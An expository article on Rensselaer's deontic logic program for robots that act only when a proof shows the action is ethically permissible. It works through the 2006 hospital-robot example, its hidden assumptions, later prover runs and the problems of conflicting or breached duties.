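# The Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus and Rensselaer's Program for Ethically Correct Robots

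## What the Rensselaer group set out to build

The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) is a formal logic for reasoning about time and events, about what people and robots know, believe and intend, and about what they ought to do. Researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) developed it for a robot ethics program they had begun in the mid-2000s. They wanted a robot that acts only when a computer has found a proof that the action is permissible under ethical rules people have chosen.

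In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) stated the general proposal that a robot should take an action only if a proof shows that the action is ethically permissible. The proof should be carried out in a deontic logic that humans have selected. Such a logic has operators for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and here it is used to express an ethical code in a form that a machine can process. A code here can be any collection of ethical rules or principles, such as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics or a hospital's list of forbidden procedures. The group did not commit to one ethical theory, and overseers could combine several, for example by using a utilitarian rule for the dosage of painkillers and a duty-based rule for mercy killing.

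In a talk from the same year, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (2006), Bringsjord broke the plan into four steps. Human overseers select a theory, principles and rules. Someone then expresses these in a deontic logic, and programmers mechanize that logic. From then on, every action needs a proof that it is permissible, and the proof must be expressible in smooth English so that the overseers can follow it.

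The 2006 paper requires proof that the robots take only permissible actions and that they perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions". Without the second requirement, a robot that did nothing would pass under most ethical codes. The exemption for ties and conflicts is large, because hard cases in ethics tend to be those in which duties conflict.

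### The fear it answered

The group set out to answer the pessimism of Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine Wired, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He expected computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 by about 2030, and thought that an intelligent robot might be possible by then. From there, he thought, it would be a small step to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. He saw self-replication as the danger common to all three technologies, because one robot can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once.

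Bringsjord and colleagues asked how anyone can ensure, and know in advance, that robots will always behave in an ethically correct way. In the talk, Bringsjord summarized Joy's answer as "We can't." The group's proposal is that we can, by demanding proofs.

The proposal answers only part of Joy's essay. It addresses a robot at work in a hospital or on a battlefield that might do something wrong there. Joy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on a future in which robotic industries compete for matter, energy and space until people can no longer afford to live, and a passage in which people leave more and more decisions to machines until switching them off would be suicide. In both stories, every action could follow the rules. An ordinary ethical code doesn't forbid a robotic firm from outbidding a farmer for land, so a check on each action would allow it unless the people who chose the code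 had anticipated this. Joy also feared malicious individuals armed with the new technologies, who would be unlikely to install the check.

Bringsjord and colleagues concede that the approach is "impotent" even for that robot if humans cannot formulate an ethical code for it. They recommend that engineers not build robots for life-or-death situations in which ethicists and computer scientists cannot express the governing principles in clear English or another natural language.

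### The people and the course of the work

Selmer Bringsjord directs the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Laboratory, where the program took place, and belonged to RPI's departments of cognitive science and computer science. Konstantine Arkoudas supplied much of the early proof software, including NDL, a proof-writing language with which RPI taught logic as a kind of programming. Paul Bello earned a doctorate at the lab in 2005 and, according to RAIR Lab's *Current Members*, now heads a section at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, who earned a doctorate there in 2013 and now works at Meta, wrote much of the later work with Bringsjord.

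The earliest relevant entry in RAIR Lab's *Publication List* is a 2004 paper by Arkoudas and Bringsjord on reasoning about what several agents know. The paper didn't deal with duty, but the group later considered it a first trial of the same method. In 2005 Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello presented a mechanized deontic logic at a symposium on machine ethics, where Bringsjord also presented a separate answer to Joy. The general statement of the approach followed in 2006, with funding from the US Air Force's research laboratory at Rome, New York. In the published version, Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that they had already implemented and demonstrated the approach.

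In 2008 Arkoudas and Bringsjord formalized the false-belief task, a test from child psychology in which a child must predict where someone will look for an object that has moved in their absence. Their logic for the task was the ancestor of DCEC. A chapter on robots governed by divine commands came out in 2012, a paper on robots with weakness of will in 2014, and a proposal to put the ethical check into the operating system in 2015. By then the US Office of Naval Research was funding joint work on moral reasoning in robots by RAIR Lab, Brown University and Tufts University. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) used DCEC to mechanize a principle about when an action with both good and harmful effects is permissible. Papers on virtue ethics and on theorem proving for ethics followed in 2018 and 2019.

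Robot ethics is still among the research interests on RPI's *Selmer Bringsjord* page, but recent work from the lab ranges more widely. Slowik's (2025) Rensselaer dissertation, *Hybrid cognitive robotics+ & explorations therein with the robot peri.2*, combines logical reasoning with deep learning in a physical robot with a manipulator. Learned components process what the robot sees, while automated reasoners and the lab's planner, Spectra, determine what it should do. The robot solved physical logic puzzles and a social deduction challenge, but did not manage to sculpt from literary prompts, work with a partly blocked view, or splint a broken bone. Another current interest is measuring intelligence, the subject of *On the Arrowian Impossibility of Machine Intelligence Measures*, which Oswald, Ferguson and Bringsjord presented at a conference in August 2025.

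### The logic a reader needs

A formula is a statement in a fixed notation. In the simplest logic, the propositional calculus, letters stand for whole statements and a few signs connect them: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then" and ↔ for "if and only if". If p is "the alarm rings" and q is "the nurse comes", then the formula p → q means "if the alarm rings, the nurse comes".

A proof is a series of steps, each of which follows by a stated rule from what is given, supposed or already established. For example, ¬q → ¬p can be proved from p → q, where p means that the alarm rings and q means that the nurse comes. Suppose that the nurse does not come (¬q), and suppose also that the alarm rings (p). Modus ponens, the rule that allows the step from P and P → Q to Q, yields q. This contradicts ¬q, so if the nurse does not come, the alarm does not ring (¬q → ¬p).

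A theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs. One of the first, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, found a proof of this theorem in 1956. Many later provers use resolution, a technique whose output few people can read. Bringsjord and colleagues insisted on natural deduction, the style used in the alarm example, in which one makes suppositions and later discharges them. They chose it because the overseers were supposed to check the robot's reasoning, and mathematicians and ethicists already argue this way.

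The formula q → p cannot be derived from p → q. A counter-model shows this by describing a situation in which everything given is true and the conclusion is false. If p stands for "the alarm sounds" and q for "the nurse comes", one counter-model is the nurse coming on her regular round while the alarm is silent. Logicians write Φ ⊢ P when P is provable from the set of formulas Φ, and Φ ⊬ P when it is not. Under the Rensselaer scheme, a robot may act when it has a proof that the action is permissible. A counter-model shows that the action's permissibility does not follow from the code and the known facts. If the prover runs out of time before finding a proof or a counter-model, it has not shown whether the action's permissibility can be proved.

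First-order logic represents the parts of a statement, using names for things, symbols for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). A small example in the 2006 paper starts from two premises, Loves(mary, tom) and ∀x∀y(Loves(x, y) → Loves(y, x)), the second of which makes love mutual. Substituting mary for x and tom for y, then applying modus ponens, gives Loves(tom, mary). The group asked readers to imagine a robot controller that discovers and runs proofs like this one.

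A modal operator is a sign placed in front of a formula to say in what way it holds, such as that someone knows it or that it ought to be so. These operators work differently from "not" and "and". Anyone who can tell whether P is true can tell whether ¬P is true, but P can be true without the nurse knowing it. Replacing one description of a person with another can also make a true sentence false. If the nurse knows that the patient in bed four is allergic to penicillin, and that patient is the mayor, it does not follow that the nurse knows the mayor is allergic. Logicians call such operators intensional. RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* explains that verbs such as "knows", "believes" and "desires" all require a logic that goes beyond the bounds of the propositional calculus and first-order logic.

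### Standard deontic logic and the missing agent

The simplest deontic logic, standard deontic logic (SDL), adds a single modal operator to the propositional calculus. ○P means "it ought to be the case that P". Bringsjord and colleagues give it three axiom schemas:

- A1: every tautology, meaning every formula that is true whatever its letters stand for, such as p ∨ ¬p.
- A2: ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q). If it ought to be that a patient on morphine has a monitor, and this patient ought to be on morphine, then this patient ought to have a monitor.
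- A3: ○P → ¬○¬P. If something ought to be so, then it is not the case that its opposite ought to be so.

SDL has two rules of inference. One is modus ponens. The other allows the step from P to ○P, but only when P has been proved, so it doesn't imply that whatever happens ought to happen. For example, "it is either raining or not raining" is a theorem, so SDL adds the harmless conclusion that this ought to be the case. "The patient is in pain" is not a theorem, so even when it is true, nothing follows from it about what ought to be.

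A3 seemed self-evident in general to the group, and it is for a single sensible rule, but it is a strong demand to make of a whole code. If one rule implies that a ward door ought to be locked at night and another implies that it ought not to be, SDL produces a contradiction, and in classical logic every formula follows from a contradiction. A robot that relies on proofs to determine which actions are permissible could then prove any action permissible. Even a well-drafted code can lead to a contradiction. A paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963 derives one from an everyday case of neglected duty.

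A more basic defect of SDL for robots is that it represents neither agents nor actions. Let P be "the patient in bed four has her medicine by eight". ○P means that this ought to be so, but does not specify whether the duty falls on the robot, the night nurse or the pharmacist. Naming the robot in P does not help much. "It ought to be that the robot delivers the medicine" could be true because a technician ought to have repaired the robot by now. A control system needs formulas of the form "this robot ought to see to it that P", which attach the "ought" to an agent. The group took such an operator from a logic by the philosopher John Horty and used it for the pair of hospital robots in their main example.

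Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction, shows how much more a realistic code requires. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch a formalization along these lines, with "Ought(x, …)" for "x ought to see to it that …":

∀x∀y∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → Ought(x, ¬p)))

For every robot x, every human y and every state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not obtain. The formula needs quantifiers and an operator that takes an agent. It also quantifies over states of affairs, which took it beyond the logics in the paper. Read literally, it obliges every robot to prevent every injury to anyone, anywhere. The English sentence seems to demand less, so whoever formalizes it has to decide how much of this obligation was intended.

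### Why logic, and what a proof is about

Bringsjord and colleagues defend the choice of logic partly by pointing out that ethicists state their theories and dilemmas in declarative sentences and reason over them. The group concedes that utilitarians attach numbers to outcomes, but argues that a claim about what one ought to do is still a sentence, and its defense is still an argument. This seems right about ethics textbooks, but it is a weaker guide to robots. A textbook case includes the relevant facts, such as that the patient is in pain and the drug is scarce, while a robot would have to find them out.

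The Rensselaer group also appeals to logic's record in computer science, a field that grew out of logic. In 2006 one could expect with some confidence that logic would succeed in robots too. Two decades later, the lab's own work qualifies that expectation. Slowik holds that precise reasoning remains necessary where safety, reliability and formal verification matter, but counts robust image recognition among the problems "simply beyond the reach of logicist techniques".

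The most important argument is about trust. The group holds that there are only two ways to establish that software is trustworthy: run it on test cases and observe the results, or look for a proof that it will behave as expected. Testing gives only an inductive argument, whose conclusion can be false even when all its premises are true, so software that has passed every trial may still fail the next. The conclusion of a valid proof must be true if its premises are. In the talk, Bringsjord said that "enumerative induction will get us killed" and that logic "is our only hope". The group is more cautious in the paper, where it says that it sees no workable approach without logic but that this does not mean there isn't one.

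The contrast with testing is valid but limited, because a proof is always about formulas. In the Rensselaer scheme, the premises include the formalized code, general truths about things like time, and a description of the robot's workplace, including the hospital's floor plan. The description might list vial seven as the painkiller for the patient in bed four, so that the premises imply that giving her its contents is permissible. If someone has put insulin in the vial, the proof is still valid, but the patient is harmed. The proof would also remain valid, and the patient could still be harmed, if the person who formalized a rule misunderstood it or if the robot's arm delivered twice the dose named in the formula.

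Further proof from the same premises cannot expose such errors. People find them by inspecting vials, calibrating arms and testing the robot, which are the inductive methods that proof was meant to replace. Proof can establish that a verdict follows from the rules and facts. This is useful, particularly when many rules interact, but it is much weaker than a guarantee that the robot will behave ethically.

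## The 2006 method, worked through on two hospital robots

Bringsjord and colleagues described their method in general terms and then tried it on two robots in an intensive care unit. The example is small enough to check by hand, and checking it shows that the good outcome depends on the premise that the robots do what they ought to do.

### From an ethical code to a query

First, ethicists write the ethical code in English. For a hospital robot, the code has to classify particular medical procedures as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context, not just state broad principles. One entry, for example, would cover withholding a painkiller from a patient in severe pain.

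Someone then translates the code into formulas of a chosen logic. The vocabulary for a hospital would include predicates such as Medication, Surgical-Procedure and Patient, as well as the functions of arithmetic. Engineers add general truths that an ethicist would not normally write down, for example that if one event is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third. They also add facts about the site. The group expected the code, the general truths and the site facts to total no more than four million formulas.

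Next, programmers encode the logic's proof rules. They leave out its semantics, which defines when a formula is true, because a theorem prover uses only the proof rules. A robot or an overseer can then send queries to the prover and to a model finder, which looks for a counter-model.

When neither program settles whether an action is permissible, the robot must consult humans and suspend its behavior while a team of overseers works on the case. The overseers use an interactive reasoning system, such as RAIR Lab's Slate or Arkoudas's Athena, which lets a person build an argument with help from automated provers. In the 2006 talk, Bringsjord called this the "twist" in the plan and said people have to help "because machines are such dim reasoners".

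Whether suspending the robot is safe depends on its job. The ventilator keeps running while a robot waits for permission to switch it off, but a robot that stops to ask whether it may withhold a painkiller is already withholding it while it waits.

The paper requires that robots in the finished system take only permissible actions and perform the obligatory ones. Checking each proposed action addresses the first requirement, but it doesn't make a robot perform an obligatory action it hasn't proposed. In the hospital example, the group filled this gap with an assumption.

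### A logic of agents and choices

For the example, the group needed a logic in which duties belong to agents. Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, had argued that what an agent ought to do is not the same as what it ought to be that the agent does, and had built a logic around the difference. Murakami (2004), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic*, supplied axioms for a simplified version, which is also decidable: some procedure always ends with a correct yes or no on whether a formula is provable. The group called the result MADL. It has two operators that matter here:

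- Ought(R, P) means that agent R ought to see to it that P.
- Does(R, P) means that agent R sees to it that P.

In *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, Lyon and van Berkel (2024) explain this kind of logic with the example of two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding toward each other on a two-lane road. ("STIT" stands for "seeing to it that".) Each can keep left or keep right, so there are four outcomes, which logicians call possible worlds. They collide in the two worlds where one keeps left and the other keeps right.

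A choice rules out some worlds but usually leaves more than one open. If Jade keeps left, she rules out both worlds in which she is on the right, but Kai may still be on either side. An agent sees to it that P when P is true in every world that the agent's choice leaves open. So Jade sees to it that she is on the left, but not that there is no collision, even if Kai happens to keep left too and they pass safely. The logic also assumes that agents are independent, so nothing Jade chooses can take away one of Kai's options.

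Horty's account of "ought" borrows from the theory of choice under uncertainty. Each world has a value, and one choice dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and sometimes better. When an agent has finitely many options, it ought to see to it that P if P is true in every world left open by its undominated choices. With infinitely many options, an agent can have duties even if no choice is best. Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, describes an agent that can pick any whole number, where a larger number is always better. This agent ought to pick a number greater than two.

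### Two robots and four codes

Bringsjord and colleagues set their 2006 example in 2020. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but should slowly come off it as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain that only a very costly drug controls. The group considers one dubious action for each robot. R1 could end H1's life support without human authorization so that her organs can go to five people who will otherwise soon die. R2 could delay H2's pain medication to save money for a struggling hospital. The formulas use *term* for the first action and *delay* for the second.

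Four formulas connect what the robots do with how good the result is. For example, (Does(R1, ¬term) ∧ Does(R2, ¬delay)) → (+!!) means that if R1 sees to it that life support continues and R2 sees to it that the drug is not delayed, the best outcome results. The full ranking is:

| R1 sees to it that | R2 sees to it that | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| life support continues | the drug comes on time | (+!!), the best |
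| life support continues | the drug is late | (−), bad |
| life support ends | the drug comes on time | (−!), very bad |
| life support ends | the drug is late | (−!!), the worst |

The group used marks instead of numbers to avoid suggesting that someone has to measure outcomes by utility. As a result, the example makes little use of its underlying logic. In Horty's semantics, duties come from the values of worlds. If the four outcomes had the values that the ranking suggests, continuing life support would be better than ending it whatever R2 did, and prompt medication would be better than delay whatever R1 did. Both robots' duties would then follow from the ranking, and no one would need to supply a code. But the marks in the example are only labels and don't affect what anyone ought to do.

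The duties come from four candidate codes instead:

- J → Ought(R1, term). J is a harsh utilitarian code under which R1 ought to end life support.
- O → Ought(R2, ¬delay). O is closer to common sense, and under it R2 ought to see to it that the drug is not delayed.
- (J* → J) ∧ (J* → Ought(R2, delay)). J* includes J and adds that R2 ought to delay the drug.
- (O* → O) ∧ (O* → Ought(R1, ¬term)). O* includes O and adds that R1 ought to see to it that life support does not end.

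The group printed the formulas for J* and O* without brackets. Under the usual conventions, the printed line for O* means only that O* and O together imply R1's duty, so neither O nor the best outcome would follow from O*. The English version beside the formula shows that the group meant the reading given here. The English version of J* mistakenly assigns the duty to delay the drug to R1, while the formula assigns it to R2. These slips are harmless to people who read the paper with good will, but a prover would work with whichever formula it received.

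The group then assumed each code in turn and checked whether the best outcome could be proved, which was possible only under O*. The table shows what each code implies if the robots do as they ought.

| Code | R1 | R2 | Provable outcome | Is (+!!) provable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | ends life support | undetermined | none | no |
| O | undetermined | gives the drug on time | none | no |
| J* | ends life support | delays the drug | (−!!) | no |
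| O* | continues life support | gives the drug on time | (+!!) | yes |

The three negative answers have different causes. J* leads to the worst outcome. O leads to nothing bad, but it leaves R1 without instructions, so there is a counter-model in which R1 ends life support. None of these answers means that the best outcome is provably false. The formulas don't prevent two outcomes from holding at once, so even under J*, (+!!) and (−!!) could both be true without contradiction, though that would be absurd.

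These queries also serve a different purpose from the one in the general method. In the method, people choose a code, and the robot then looks for a proof that each action is permissible under it. In the example, the codes are "candidates for selection by our two robots", and the search for the best outcome selects O*. The group adds that it hopes human overseers will already have required O*. The queries make good sense as a way for overseers to compare draft codes before a robot starts work, but if robots used them to choose their own code, the ethical decision would shift to whoever ranked the outcomes.

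### From "ought" to "does"

The proof for O* is short enough to set out in full:

1. Suppose O*.
2. O* implies O, so O holds.
3. O implies Ought(R2, ¬delay), so R2 ought to see to it that the drug is not delayed.
4. O* implies Ought(R1, ¬term), so R1 ought to see to it that life support does not end.
5. R1 does see to it that life support does not end, and R2 does see to it that the drug is not delayed.
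6. By the ranking, (+!!) holds.

Almost everything here is modus ponens. Line 5 is the exception, because it turns two statements about duty into two statements about behavior. The group gets it from what it calls a "natural and key assumption":

Ought(R, Ought(R, P)) → Does(R, P), where R is R1 or R2.

In words, if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it does see to it that P. Murakami gave this "key assumption" its own slide when she retold the example in her 2007 talk.

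The assumption applies to double obligations, but lines 3 and 4 contain only single ones. The proof therefore needs another step, from Ought(R, P) to Ought(R, Ought(R, P)). This is not a theorem of SDL, but it is a theorem of Horty's logic, as follows from the semantics that Lyon and van Berkel give. An agent's obligations at a moment depend on all the options at that moment, so they do not vary with what anyone then chooses. If R1 ought to continue life support, this is true in all the worlds of that moment, including all those that R1's best choices leave open. By the definition of "ought", R1 therefore ought to see to it that it ought to continue life support.

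This duty is odd, because R1 could not fail in it whatever it did. Van Berkel and Lyon (2021), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, point out that the traditional logic allows such empty obligations, including an obligation to bring about a tautology. Under "ought implies violability", one of their ten readings of the principle that "ought" implies "can", an agent has a duty only if things could turn out otherwise. Adding that principle would rule out every double obligation, because no choice at the moment can change what an agent ought to do. The group's assumption would then have nothing to apply to, and the proof would stop at line 4.

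Bringsjord and colleagues present double obligations as the more stringent kind. In their illustration, you may be obliged to arrive on time for a meeting, but your duty is more severe if you are obliged to see to it that you are obliged to do so. In Horty's logic, however, every obligation brings a double obligation with it. Assuming that R1 and R2 meet their double obligations therefore amounts to assuming that they do everything they ought to do, not only their gravest duties.

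The step from obligation to action cannot be a theorem of the logic either. In Lyon and van Berkel's example, Jade ought to keep left and could, but sees to it that she doesn't, and the logic describes this without contradiction. The group wrote that proving the stringency of obligations requires human oversight and an interactive system, and compared the formula to the modal logic theorem that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. The comparison may suit the step from single to double obligation, but not the step to action. Nobody can prove that step in the logic, even with human oversight, so someone has to add it as a premise.

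Without that premise, the argument still shows that under O*, R1 ought to continue life support and R2 ought to give the drug on time. Because agents are independent, both do so in at least one world. If the ranking holds throughout the moment, the best outcome is therefore possible, but the proof no longer shows that it will happen.

Most importantly, the check on individual actions still works. In this logic, an action is permissible when the agent has no duty to see to the opposite. O* gives R1 a duty to see to it that life support does not end, so ending it is provably not permissible, and a robot that acts only when it can prove an action permissible would refuse. The logic also excludes contradictory duties, so R2's duty to give the drug on time implies that doing so is permissible. Neither result requires a premise about whether robots behave well.

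The same check shows how incomplete O is. Under O, R1 cannot prove that either ending or continuing life support is permissible. It would have to stop and consult its overseers, which in this case leaves the patient alive.

So the assumption matters for the prediction that the patients will be fine. The group had hoped that proofs would establish both of its conditions, including the one that robots perform their obligatory actions. In the example, that condition is a premise and reappears as part of the conclusion. An engineer can sensibly read the premise as a specification that R1 and R2 be built to carry out every duty their provers derive. But somebody then has to verify that the control software meets the specification, and the hospital proof doesn't help with that. The group's later logic, DCEC, has a related rule for inferring an intention from an obligation.

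### The 2005 implementation

In 2005, Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded a natural deduction system for Horty's logic in Athena, so that a computer could check every step of a proof in the logic. Bringsjord and colleagues cite this encoding as their evidence that the example works. They also found that it could share a substantial part of its code with their earlier implementation of a logic of knowledge.

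Lyon and van Berkel call the Athena encoding an important first step, but note that it had no search procedure guaranteed to terminate, did not construct explicit proofs by itself, and gave no explanation when a search failed. In the hospital example, a checked proof is enough to establish the yes answer, but each no answer requires a counter-model or an exhaustive search, because a prover that has not found a proof may not have searched for long enough. MADL is decidable, so a suitable procedure exists, but the encoding did not include one.

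Lyon and van Berkel worked out such a procedure in 2024. It returns either a proof or a counter-model for any formula of the logic, and it detects loops so that it always ends. Its suggested uses include finding an agent's duties in a situation and checking whether a choice complies with them or whether the agent can still fulfill all its duties together. The procedure comes much closer to what the general method needs from its prover, though Lyon and van Berkel caution that it might not suit decisions a machine must make quickly.

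Bringsjord and colleagues also invited readers to verify the example with any standard first-order prover. Their recipe turns the operators and connectives into functions and adds a predicate T for "is a theorem", so that part of O* becomes O-star ==> T(o(r1, n(term))), where o stands for "ought" and n for "not". Here T applies to R1's duty, which is not a theorem but only follows from supposing O*. This can cause a problem with the rule that whatever is a theorem is also obligatory. If a reader codes that rule as "if T(x), then T(o(r1, x))", the prover will derive an obligation from every supposition marked T. For example, if "the patient is in pain" is marked T, the prover will derive that R1 ought to see to it that she is in pain.

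### What the Hyper runs confirmed

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, who were outside the Rensselaer program, ran the example on the first-order theorem prover Hyper in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014). Hyper can also decide certain description logics, which are designed for classifying things and relating them to one another. The researchers rewrote the example in SDL rather than MADL, translated this into a description logic, and translated the result into the clauses that Hyper takes as input.

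They used SDL because Murakami had remarked in 2004 that her version of Horty's logic has no "essential differences" from it. She meant this as a criticism, because the "ought" of her logic obeys the same general laws as the "ought" of SDL and so leads to the same paradoxes. In one of these, due to Alf Ross, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. But sharing such paradoxes doesn't mean that two logics can express the same things.

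With two robots, one action each and nobody else on the ward, the simplification to SDL changes none of the answers. It does change what the formulas mean. R1's duty under J becomes ○act(ag1, term), where act(ag1, term) is a single letter of the propositional calculus and the robot's name is only part of its label, so the duty no longer belongs to the robot. This is the "it ought to be that" reading that Bringsjord and colleagues had rejected as no use for robots that act. The SDL version also replaces "R2 sees to it that the drug is not delayed" with "R2 does not delay the drug". In a hospital the second can be true when the first is false, for instance when R2 does nothing wrong but the pharmacy is closed.

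Furbach and colleagues put the four ranking formulas under the ought-operator as well, so that the ranking also holds in the ideal worlds, where all duties are met. They then used Hyper to show that the formulas, together with O*, are inconsistent with the claim that (+!!) may permissibly fail. The same result can be derived by hand. O* yields ○¬act(ag1, term) and ○¬act(ag2, delay), and the ranking yields ○((¬act(ag1, term) ∧ ¬act(ag2, delay)) → (+!!)). SDL's axiom A2, which carries "ought" across a conditional, then gives ○(+!!).

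That conclusion means that the best outcome *ought* to come about. Furbach and colleagues say the test shows that it "will come to pass", but their version has no counterpart to the assumption that robots do what they ought to do. Without one, nothing follows about how the robots will actually behave.

In *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, Furbach and Schon (2014) use SDL to model a psychological task in which people look for violations of a rule. They suggest that a situation that complies with all its norms corresponds to a world that is ideal by its own standards, meaning that whatever ought to be true in it is true. Adding the group's assumption to the hospital example is like stipulating that the real ward is such a world, so that (+!!) follows from ○(+!!).

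The runs confirm the part of the example about duties. Given the formulas, O* makes the best outcome obligatory, and further tests showed that J, J* and O do not. Because Hyper is a decision procedure for this logic, its negative answers show that no proof exists. Pellet, a separate reasoner for description logics, agreed on O*, and both programs took about two and a half seconds. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015) is a shorter account of the same experiment, with the same times, so it is not a second confirmation. The runs do not test the Athena code, Horty's logic of agency, or the claim that the robots will behave.

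### When somebody breaks a duty

Even if R1 and R2 were perfectly reliable, they would work alongside people who are not. Bringsjord and colleagues list this first among the problems that threaten their approach. Their two conditions make no provision for what a robot should do once someone has already failed in a duty, and Chisholm's paradox shows that this is hard to add. In their version, Jones is a human surgeon:

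1. ○s: it ought to be that Jones performs lifesaving surgery.
2. ○(s → t): it ought to be that if Jones performs the surgery, he tells the patient that he is going to.
3. ¬s → ○¬t: if Jones does not perform the surgery, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to.
4. ¬s: Jones does not perform the surgery.

The group thinks this has probably happened in some hospital. But A2 turns the second statement into ○s → ○t, which together with the first gives ○t. The third and fourth give ○¬t. So Jones both ought and ought not to tell the patient, which contradicts axiom A3. A robot with these premises could prove any action permissible.

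Furbach and colleagues gave Hyper the same puzzle, using theft as the example. A man ought not to steal, but he does. If he steals, he ought to be punished. It also ought to be that if he does not steal, he is not punished. Hyper found these four statements inconsistent.

They also looked at two other ways of writing it. One puts the rule about punishing thieves inside the ought-operator, as ○(s → p), where s now means that the man steals and p that he is punished. The set is then consistent, but the rule adds nothing because it already follows from the ban on stealing. Worse, the remaining statements imply that the thief ought not to be punished. The other version keeps "ought" in the second half of both rules, as s → ○p and ¬s → ○¬p. This set is consistent and correctly implies that the thief ought to be punished, but the rule protecting the innocent is now redundant because it follows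 from the fact that he stole.

Furbach and colleagues prefer this last version. Anyone writing a hospital code would then have to know to put every conditional duty in that form, although "it ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient" is also good English. Bringsjord and colleagues looked for a solution in the logic itself, and in 2006 they were already trying to adapt and mechanize deontic logics that can handle duties that arise when other duties are breached.

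## Changing the ethical code while keeping the machinery

In the hospital example, Bringsjord and colleagues swapped one ethical code for another and left everything else alone. They meant the whole method to work this way, and they describe their goal as technology that supports whatever ethical theory its users prefer. One hospital could load a utilitarian code and another a Kantian or religious one, and both could use the same theorem prover to enforce their codes.

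### What changes and what stays

Write Φ_C for the formalized code, Ω for the general truths and Φ_D for the facts about the site. The prover pools the three sets and searches for a proof that an action a is permissible:

Φ_C ∪ Ω ∪ Φ_D ⊢ Permissible(a)

Overseers change the ethical code by replacing Φ_C. The rules of inference, the prover and the other two sets are supposed to stay the same.

In practice the other two sets depend on the code. A utilitarian rule about painkillers requires facts about how much relief each dose brings, and a rule against breaking promises requires a record of what the staff have promised. Ω is also not entirely free of ethics, although the group calls the concepts behind it an "ethics-free ontology". Whoever writes Ω has to decide whether switching off a ventilator counts as causing a death or as ending a treatment, and that decision changes the verdict under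 a code that forbids killing but tolerates letting die.

Combining theories by domain, as in the group's pairing of a utilitarian rule for painkillers with a duty-based one for mercy killing, runs into trouble where the domains overlap. Suppose that the dose of morphine that best relieves a dying patient's pain will also shorten her life. Writing *give* for giving that dose, the two codes might contain:

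- BestRelief(give) → Ought(R2, give)
- HastensDeath(give) → Ought(R2, ¬give)

Both conditions are true of this dose, so R2 has contradictory duties. SDL and Horty's logic both exclude these, so every formula becomes provable. Overseers can add a rule about which code takes precedence, but neither theory supplies one that the other's supporters would accept. (The same patient is a standard case for the doctrine of double effect, which the group later mechanized.)

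### Divine commands

The group's religious example is divine-command ethics, the subject of a 2012 chapter by Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* counts it among the "more exotic" theories that researchers in machine ethics have explored. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, give its core tenet as, approximately, that actions are obligatory for humans if and only if God commands that they be performed. With Commands(x, P) for "God commands x to see to it that P", one could write this in the style of the hospital example:

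∀x∀P (Human(x) → (Ought(x, P) ↔ Commands(x, P)))

The double arrow makes every command a duty (right to left) and rules out any other duties (left to right). A robot needs the second half to show that anything is permissible. For example, to show that R1 may move a patient's bed, the prover must derive that God has not commanded R1 to leave it where it is, and therefore that R1 has no duty to do so. A list of commands doesn't imply this, because the list may be incomplete. Overseers would have to add an axiom that the list contains every command, which is a strong assumption even for someone who believes in God.

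The tenet also covers only humans, so a further axiom has to specify whether robots receive their own commands or inherit those of the people they work for. Not all believers would accept the operator, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* explains that these views all appeal to God's will, but some deny that commanding is the relevant act. Once overseers have made these choices, though, a prover can handle the code like any other.

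### Good deeds that nobody owes

The 2006 paper assumes that the central concepts of any ethical code include permission, obligation and prohibition. In 2017, Bringsjord took up the question of whether robots can be more moral than humans. He argued that most deontic logics cannot express enough of morality, and proposed a hierarchy of ethical categories for robots and people. Above obligation, the hierarchy has two levels of supererogatory actions, which are good but go beyond duty. Bringsjord's example is the self-sacrifice of the US Rangers who fought at Pointe du Hoc in the Second World War. The hierarchy also includes suberogatory actions, which are bad but not forbidden.

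SDL can represent such actions only as optional, ¬○P ∧ ¬○¬P. This formula applies both to running into a burning ward to save a stranger and to humming a tune.

Loading different axioms into Φ_C isn't enough to add these categories. A robot that took only permissible actions and performed every obligatory one could still do nothing while a hospital ward burned, if nobody had given it a duty to help. The hierarchy requires new operators and a further condition for when a robot should do more than its duty.

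The hierarchy also depends on contested ethical views. Bringsjord expected committed Kantians to resist it because their theories concentrate on obligation. A rescue that would count as upper-level supererogatory for a human counts only as lower-level for an imagined robot, for reasons connected with consciousness. Bringsjord also holds that a full version would have to rest on a theory of intrinsic value. Overseers who rejected any of these views would need a different hierarchy.

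### Norms that depend on the situation

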